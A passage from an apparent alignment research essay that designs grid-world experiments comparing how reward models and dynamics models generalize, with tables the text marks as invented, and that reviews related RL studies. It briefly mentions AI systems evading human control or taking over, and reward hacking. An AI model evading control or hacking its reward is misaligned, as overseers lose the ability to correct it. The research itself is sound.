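A second argument for this view is that checking a solution, such as a proof, is usually easier than finding one. This is a good reason to expect a reward model to generalize better than a policy, but a dynamics model isn't a policy. Recognizing the exit of a maze is easier than finding the way there, but predicting the result of one step is easy too. In a model-based agent, a planner finds the solution, and it can test its plans in the dynamics model without any further training data. This argument therefore leaves open which of the two learned models generalizes better.

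Caution is also a workable strategy for reward models, since an agent that treats every unfamiliar outcome as bad will usually avoid harm. In the grid, a cautious agent might not move toward a marker in an unfamiliar place. That would be safer than confidently pursuing the wrong goal, but the reward model would still be wrong about the marker, so its generalization gap would not shrink. Caution also requires the model to detect that something is unfamiliar, and a reward model that ignores the marker would not detect anything unusual about entering the old corner.

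Language models can judge whether an action is ethical about as well as they handle many other questions, but Soares anticipated this finding and doesn't consider it much evidence either way. Predicting which actions people would approve of takes knowledge about the world. An agent's reward model has to use that knowledge when it ranks plans, and training may or may not lead it to do so. In the linear example, the latent state contained the marker feature, but the reward model gave it only half the weight.

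### What each view predicts

A matched experiment would give the dynamics model and the reward model equally informative targets and equally good state coverage, and test both under new conditions. These arguments lead to different predictions about the component gap, which is positive when the reward model generalizes worse than the dynamics model.

| Argument | Expected component gap with matched data | Result that would count against it |
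|---|---|---|
| Unequal data cause the gap | Close to zero, after a large gap under ordinary training | The gap stays about as large |
| The world has a shorter true description than the goal | Smaller but still positive, and larger for more complex reward functions | No gap even with a very complex reward function |
| Rewards are easier to learn | Zero or negative | A small reward model does worse than an equally small dynamics model on the same frozen representation |
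| The goal is a free parameter | Large unless the data include cases where candidate goals disagree | The reward model reliably finds the intended goal without such cases |

Some of these arguments are compatible. In the invented figures at the start of this section, matching with rich data reduced the component gap from 46 points to 6. That would support the view that unequal data cause most of the gap, but simplicity could still explain the remaining 6 points. To check, a researcher could make the reward function more complex and see whether the remaining gap grew. Soares's argument combines the unequal evidence, the simple structure of good reasoning and the free parameter, so a result against one of them would not refute the others.

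A matched experiment would also be only weak evidence about his forecast, which concerns systems far more capable than any that could be trained on a grid. He says that most of the advance evidence he expects has already appeared, so people who are skeptical now may remain so until it is too late. He says some things could change his mind, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence or systems that pass certain capability levels without a sharp left turn, but he admits that he can't specify those levels in advance.

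Even if a matched experiment found no gap, the practical problem would remain wherever developers can't obtain equal data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes to improve generalization by training on more types of decisions in more contexts, including whether to evade human control and how to run the world if the opportunity arose. This treats the problem as partly one of coverage. The proposal also warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. Unlike an experimenter who moves the marker in the grid, a developer can't give an AI system a real chance to take over the world and record what it does. However much data the developer collects on decisions like that, it will consist of simulations and descriptions.

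## Experiments that equalize the training conditions

A matched experiment trains the dynamics model, reward model and value function under conditions that are as similar as possible, then measures how much of the gap in generalization between them remains. The toy grid suits this well because it runs on a laptop and the simulator can supply every correct answer. The experiment needs four versions, one with the usual unequal data, one with equal supervision density, one with equal coverage, and one with both equalized. Each control also changes something besides the factor it targets, so the design has to include a check for each side effect.

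### One dataset and separate networks

So far the grid has had an open floor and a marker that stays in one corner, which favors the dynamics model. A marker that never moves leaves two reward rules possible. Walls that never moved would likewise leave two movement rules possible, since "moves into (5, 6) fail" and "moves into a cell with a wall fail" would both fit all the data. To treat the two models alike, the experiment should vary the walls as much as the marker.

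One design divides the 100 cells of a 10 by 10 grid at random into five groups of 20. During training, one group holds the walls and another holds the marker. Two other groups take these roles during testing, and the fifth stays empty. In each episode, eight of the 20 wall cells contain a wall and one of the 20 marker cells contains the marker. The researcher discards any layout that cuts off part of the floor. The networks take three 10 by 10 maps as input, showing the agent, the marker and the walls.

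As before, the behavior policy wanders with some drift toward the marker. It collects 50,000 transitions, of which 200 have a nonzero reward. The simulator records the next cell and the reward for every transition, and all the networks train on the same batches in the same order. To repeat the experiment with video, a researcher could use Hansen and Wang's MMBench2 dataset, which has true actions and rewards on every trajectory as well as live simulators.

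Real systems often train their components on different data. Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, pretrain a dynamics model on data without rewards and learn the reward function only from new data the agent collects for its task. On many tasks, fine-tuning the pretrained model alone didn't speed up learning. They traced the failure to the mismatch between the old and new data, and fixed much of it by replaying relevant old data. In such a system, a difference in how well the components generalize could come entirely from this difference in training data.

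The networks should be separate and of equal size. Suppose each has two hidden layers of 256 units and takes the three maps and the move as input. The reward model then has 144,129 parameters, while a dynamics model that predicts which of 100 cells comes next has 169,572, because its output layer is larger. A dynamics model that predicts one of five outcomes (up, down, left, right or no movement) has 145,157. But this version builds in the assumption that a move shifts the agent by the same amount everywhere, which helps it in new layouts. The researcher should run both versions and report whether the choice matters.

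Separate networks also let researchers replace one component without disturbing another. When Levy and colleagues moved robots from a simulator to the real world, they found that updating the shared encoder on real data completely destroyed performance, because the frozen reward model and value function were receiving latent states unlike any from their training. A researcher who saw only the drop in performance might have blamed the reward model, although its parameters hadn't changed.

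The three networks get the same number of training steps. Their best learning rates may differ, so the researcher tries the same number of learning rates for each network and picks the best using fresh transitions from the training conditions. The reward model's generalization gap is meaningful only if the model detects most of the rewarded steps in familiar conditions.

### Changing the layout and the goal separately

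There are four test conditions:

| | Training markers | New markers |
|---|---|---|
| Training layouts | Error on fresh but familiar data | Only the goal changes |
| New layouts | Only the movement rules change | Both change |

Without the two middle conditions, a failure is hard to interpret. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes an agent whose reward model couldn't reliably guide any plan when two cues changed at once. That result alone doesn't show how much each change contributed.

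New markers are harder for the reward model and new walls are harder for the dynamics model, so a balanced comparison is between the reward model's generalization gap on new markers and the dynamics model's gap on new layouts.

A test on uniformly sampled steps would miss most of the reward model's mistakes about the goal. Half of the reward model's test steps should therefore enter the marker's cell or an empty cell that sometimes held the marker during training. Half of the dynamics model's test steps should run into a wall or enter a free cell that sometimes held a wall during training.

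### Equalizing supervision density

The simplest control is to hide next-cell labels from the dynamics model until it has as little supervision as the reward model. The number of labels to keep depends on how supervision is measured. The 50,000 reward labels hold about as much information, in bits, as 950 next-cell labels, so by that measure the dynamics model should keep 950. If only the rewarded steps count as informative, it should keep 200. Neither number is uniquely right, so a careful researcher would run both.

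Hiding labels also reduces coverage. In a single layout with 400 equally common pairs of cell and move, keeping 950 labels at random would leave about 37 pairs without any, and keeping 200 would leave about 240. The reward model still has labels for every pair, even if most of them are zero. The researcher can reduce this side effect by spreading the 950 labels evenly, with two or three for each pair.

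In a shared network, the next-state targets also train the encoder. Hiding them weakens the representation that the reward model uses, so both models get worse and the component gap may barely change. Separate networks avoid this, but the dynamics model could still become so weak that it fails in familiar conditions too, which would shrink its generalization gap for the wrong reason. It should therefore have to pass the same kind of test as the reward model.

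The opposite approach is to give the reward model more supervision. Suppose every open cell displays one of four symbols, in equal numbers and in a new arrangement each episode. A synthetic reward function gives 0, 1, 2 or 3 points for entering a cell, depending on its symbol. There are 24 ways to assign the four point values to the symbols, so the reward model can learn 24 synthetic rewards alongside the real one. Each label carries up to 2 bits, as much as a next-cell label, but all 24 together still carry only 2 bits because the symbol determines them all. More synthetic rewards add information only if they depend on different features of the state.

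Making the reward dense also changes the function the model has to learn. A model can learn to read symbols very well without learning anything about the marker, so the researcher should report errors on the synthetic and real rewards separately. If the synthetic rewards generalize as well as the dynamics, predicting a reward isn't inherently harder than predicting a next cell. If predictions of the real reward also improve, the extra targets helped the network represent the grid.

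Rewarding progress also makes supervision denser, but it changes the task even more. To reward each step toward the marker, the reward model has to account for the shortest route around the walls, which makes it resemble a value function. Its error would then rise in new layouts, although the original reward doesn't depend on the layout.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026) trained a robotics reward model on opening a drawer, where the benchmark's reward is dense, and tested it on closing the drawer, where the reward is mostly all or nothing. When the arm moved at random, the benchmark's reward was almost always zero, but the model still predicted intermediate scores. Part of its measured error therefore came from the difference between the two kinds of reward, and the intermediate scores might still have been a reasonable measure of progress.

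### Equalizing coverage

To equalize coverage, the researcher collects data without a task. If the simulator can start the agent in any cell, the easiest way is to try every move equally often from every cell. With 400 cell-move pairs and 50,000 transitions, each pair would occur 125 times. If the simulator always starts the agent in the same place, an exploring policy can seek out the pairs it has tried least.

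Even coverage also avoids the problem Lambert and colleagues had on Cart Pole, where the dynamics model had little data near the new goals. However, it changes the density of the rewards. If the agent tries every state-action pair equally often, it enters a marker in the corner 250 times and a marker with four open sides 500 times, compared with 200 times under the original policy. A label that equals 1 in 1% of cases carries about 0.08 bits, twice as much as before. The researcher can change coverage alone by replacing the surplus rewarded steps with other steps, but to change both coverage and reward density, they have to use the new data to recalculate how many next-cell labels to hide.

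Even with matched data, some state-action pairs will be rarer than others, especially in environments too large to cover evenly. The researcher should plot each model's error against the number of times the test pair occurs in training. If the reward model has higher error only because more of its test pairs are rare, its curve will lie close to the other model's. If its error is higher even among pairs that occur equally often, the number of visits can't explain the difference.

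Choosing what to count is harder. The step into (10, 10) from the left might occur 125 times, but if the marker was elsewhere every time, those steps provide no evidence about the reward for reaching a marker in that cell. Counting complete states doesn't help, because every state with a new marker position has a count of zero. It is more useful to count steps into a marked cell in each part of the grid for the reward model, and moves into a wall for the dynamics model.

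Equal coverage may still fail to separate rival reward functions, as with the "corner" and "marker" models when the marker never leaves the corner. A direct check is to list the plausible reward functions and count the training steps on which they disagree. With 20 equally common marker positions, one of which is the corner, the "corner" model is wrong on about 95% of the rewarded steps, so it is easy to rule out.

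The check covers only the alternative models that someone thinks of. A reward model that gives a reward for the marker only in the 20 familiar cells also fits all the training data, and so does a dynamics model in which walls block the agent only in the 20 familiar wall cells. No amount of data from the training conditions can exclude either one. This ambiguity remains, but the design makes it equal for the reward and dynamics models.

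### Equalizing the value targets

The value function can train on three kinds of targets, each with one more source of error:

1. Exact values, which the researcher calculates from the true dynamics and rewards.
2. Monte Carlo returns from the recorded episodes, which add noise.
3. Bootstrapped targets, which depend on the network's own changing estimates.

All three targets should describe the same policy, or the comparison will mix differences in target quality with differences in which policy the targets describe. The behavior policy is a convenient choice because its recorded returns are unbiased estimates of its value. For each combination of layout and marker, the exact values come from solving a system of about 90 linear equations, one for each open cell. The researcher has to solve a new system for every test condition because new walls and new markers both change the correct values.

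If the value function generalizes badly even with exact targets, the function itself is hard to generalize, or the network or coverage is inadequate. If it fails only with bootstrapped targets, the cause is how it learns. Exact targets can also give the value function better information than the other two components have, because an exact value reflects every wall and reward between the agent and the marker, including those in parts of the grid that the recordings may not cover. Its result with exact targets is therefore best read as a lower limit on its error.

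Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used a similar approach to study Q-learning in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*. They used eight environments, including several grids, that were small enough to calculate the correct values. They started with a version of Q-learning that uses the true dynamics and rewards and updates every state and action. They then replaced the true dynamics and rewards with sampled transitions, and finally with transitions from a memory of past experience, which is close to how agents usually train.

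"Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms" isolates the effect of bootstrapping by comparing the values that a network learned with the best fit to the correct values that the same network could represent. The version of the algorithm with full knowledge of the environment has no sampling error, so the remaining difference comes from bootstrapping. This difference was often large for small networks and much smaller for large ones. Training diverged in only 0.9% of the experiments, and data that covered states and actions more broadly tended to give better results.

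In the grid, networks of 256 units might lose little from bootstrapping. But the version with full knowledge trains on every state and action, leaving no unfamiliar ones to test it on. Adding new layouts and markers to the same sequence would show whether bootstrapping also widens the generalization gap.

### Scoring the components

We can use prediction errors to find the steps each model gets wrong, and oracle substitution to measure how much those mistakes reduce the agent's success. The grid is small enough for the planner to calculate the best plan under any learned model exactly, without a value function. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the marker. All the numbers are invented, and "new conditions" means that both the layout and the marker are new.

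| Components | Training conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Both learned | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| True dynamics, learned reward | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Learned dynamics, true reward | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Both true | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under new conditions, substituting the true reward function adds 0.36 if it is done first and 0.46 if it is done after substituting the true dynamics, averaging 0.41. Substituting the true dynamics adds 0.04 if it is done first and 0.14 if it is done second, averaging 0.09. Under the training conditions, the averages are 0.04 for the reward and 0.02 for the dynamics. The generalization gap is therefore 0.41 − 0.04 = 0.37 for the reward model and 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07 for the dynamics model, and the component gap is 0.37 − 0.07 = 0.30.

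Testing the value function requires a different planner, which looks one step ahead using the true dynamics and rewards. With exact values for the behavior policy, this planner always reaches the marker because each best step leads to a cell with a higher value, so any failures must come from errors in the learned values. This tests the value function only in combination with perfect dynamics and rewards. To measure its contribution on the same terms as the others, the researcher would need a planner that uses all three components, and would need to run it with all eight combinations of learned and true components.

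A component can also score well here and still predict badly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an agent that simulates two candidate policies and compares them before it accepts a change to its behavior. The researchers replaced the true environment in these simulations with a small dynamics model, trained on 50 episodes of random exploration, and changed nothing else. The agent still avoided reward hacking and performed as well as before. Their explanation is that the simulations only have to rank the two policies correctly. The substitution alone would therefore suggest that the dynamics model had no important errors, but its errors might matter to a planner that needs precise predictions. The experiment should report both the agent's performance after the substitution and the model's prediction accuracy.

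### Dividing the gap between the causes

Suppose the researcher runs all four versions of the experiment and finds these component gaps, which are again invented:

| | Original coverage | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original density | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Equal density | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Equalizing density lowers the gap by 0.10 if it comes first, but by only 0.07 if coverage is already equal. Equalizing coverage lowers it by 0.15 if it comes first and by 0.12 if it comes second. The two controls overlap, perhaps because rare pairs of state and action are also the ones with the fewest informative labels. Averaging over the two orders gives

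density's share = (0.10 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.085

coverage's share = (0.15 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.135

The shares add up to 0.22, and a gap of 0.08 remains. In this example, coverage matters more than density whichever is equalized first. The averages would not show whether the ranking depended on the order, so the results should also include the four original numbers.

The 0.08 is the direct effect under this matching, and it may still include the effects of other confounds, such as the choice of loss, the size of the output layer or a test that is harder for one component. It would also change if the researcher matched the data by hiding dynamics labels instead of adding rewards, so both versions are worth running.

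The remainder could also be noise. If the component gap has a standard deviation of 0.10 across training runs, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 0.02. Each share combines four such averages and divides by two, so its standard error is also 0.02 if the runs are independent. A remaining gap of 0.08 would then be four standard errors from zero. With only four runs per version, the standard error would be 0.05, and the same result would be weak evidence that any gap remains. Each run trains five small networks (dynamics, reward and three value functions), so 25 runs of each of the four versions require 500 networks.

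### Studies that control part of the problem

A search found no study that equalizes both supervision density and coverage between a dynamics model and a reward model. The closest studies control one factor or compare other components. For example, Sun and colleagues varied the coverage of a critic's training data but not the density of its targets.

Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, separated learning about the world from learning about the task. Their agent, a version of MuZero that also predicts its own later latent states, first explored the game Crafter for 150 million steps with only a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The researchers then trained it for a million steps on the game's real rewards, carrying over some or all of its components. They compared it with agents that used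 Q-learning, which has no dynamics model, in one or both phases. The score summarizes how often the agent completed each of 22 achievements, and gives rare achievements more weight than the total reward does.

| Exploration | Training on the task | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a model | With a model | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| With a model | Without | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Without | With a model | 6.2 | 9.3 |
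| Without | Without | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | With a model | 4.4 | 8.5 |

Walker and colleagues first transferred only the encoder, then added the other components step by step to find out which ones mattered. Transferring the policy network and the dynamics model each helped, but transferring the reward and value predictions for the current state made no difference.

The reward predictions had been trained on the curiosity reward and had no chance to learn what the game rewards, so this result doesn't show that knowledge of dynamics transfers and knowledge of rewards doesn't. The experiment is a good model for testing components one at a time, but its training conditions were very unequal, with 150 million steps of experience before the first task reward.

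The learned dynamics didn't always carry over. On Meta-World, where the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, the pretrained agent did slightly better than one trained from scratch, but only for the first 20 million of about 85 million frames. Walker and colleagues suspect that the pretrained agent's knowledge of the robot arm was not enough without knowledge of the objects.

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) match coverage more closely in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*. Their agent also explores without a reward, in environments that vary in size, terrain or number of objects. After exploration, the researchers label all the recorded data with rewards for a new task, train a reward model on it, and then train a policy inside the learned dynamics model. The dynamics and reward models therefore learn from the same transitions, all of which have reward labels.

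The study compares ways of choosing the next environment to explore. The simplest picks one at random. The study's own method, WAKER, favors environments where the dynamics model seems least accurate, judging by how much several copies of it disagree. The table shows scores on tasks in which the agent pushes colored blocks to their places. The first two rows are averages over the worst 10 of 100 familiar environments, and the last two are over environments with one more block than the agent saw in training.

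| Test | WAKER, curious agent | Random choice, curious agent | Random choice, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, point robot | 0.711 | 0.397 | 0.000 |
| Sorting, car robot | 0.894 | 0.665 | 0.337 |
| Extra block, point robot | 0.530 | 0.329 | 0.093 |
| Extra block, car robot | 0.767 | 0.598 | 0.418 |

Better coverage helped in both familiar and unfamiliar environments, and the choice of environment and actions both mattered. Covering only the difficult cases was not enough, since an agent that always explored the most complex environment scored 0.240 on the first test. WAKER also reduced the dynamics model's error on the worst 10% of trajectories.

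Rigter and colleagues attribute the gains to the dynamics model. Their theory bounds the loss in return using only the dynamics error, because it assumes the agent is given the correct reward function. In the experiments, though, the reward model was also trained on the improved data, and the main results don't include its error. Repeating the test with the true reward function would show how much of the gain came from each model.

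Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, separately varied the amounts of data used to train the value function and the policy. They could do this because they chose methods that train a value function first and then derive a policy from it. They tested every combination of amounts in eight environments, using several ways to learn values and derive policies, for a total of 15,488 runs. If performance rises mainly with the data for one component, that component limits performance.

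How the policy was derived often mattered more than how the values were learned. One common method imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values. Another searches directly for high-value actions but penalizes straying from the recorded ones, and it performed about as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walking task, with the same kind of value function, the imitation method scored 99 and the other method scored 191.

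In a large maze, the penalty method was limited by the policy's data when the penalty was strong and by the value function's data when it was weak. In the grid, the limiting model could similarly depend on the planner, which decides how heavily the agent relies on each model. A researcher could train both the dynamics model and the reward model at four label counts (200, 950, 5,000 and 50,000) and score all 16 combinations with more than one planner. This would take more runs than the four versions above, but it would show whether the conclusion depends on the exact number of labels used to equalize the models.

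Park and colleagues also measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's on three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy itself visited. When the agents continued learning by acting in the environment, in many tasks only the error on the visited states fell. Performance followed that error more closely than the other two. In the grid, each model's error should likewise be measured on the states the planner reaches, as well as on the fixed test set.

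Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the study closest to the layout test, *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They created 23 datasets without rewards for two navigation environments, varying the size of the dataset, the quality of the behavior and the number of layouts. One of the six methods they compared learns a dynamics model and plans toward a goal image by minimizing the distance between predicted and goal latent states. The other five learn policies, four of them using a value function or a similar learned measure of distance or reachability.

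In one test, the agent had to reach a goal in another room through a door. All the methods trained on 3 million transitions, either with good trajectories or with none that passed through the door. These are four of the six success rates:

| Method | Good data | No trajectory through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with a dynamics model | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| Goal-conditioned Q-learning | 93.6% | 22.0% |
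| Hierarchical Q-learning | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| Policy based on learned distances (HILP) | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The planner was the weakest method on good data. When the data lacked the crucial trajectories, its performance fell less than that of the two Q-learning methods, while HILP's did not fall. The ranking changed again when Sobal and colleagues trained the methods on a few maze layouts and tested them on new ones, because only the planner coped with the new layouts. They measured how different each new maze was by counting the changes needed to turn a training maze into it.

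That result fits the view that dynamics generalize further than values, and every method used the same data. But the planner also searches for a new route at every step, while the other methods rely on policies they learned in advance. A fairer test of the value functions would also use them to guide a search, with the true dynamics in place of a learned model. The study has no learned reward model, so it can't compare how dynamics and reward generalize.
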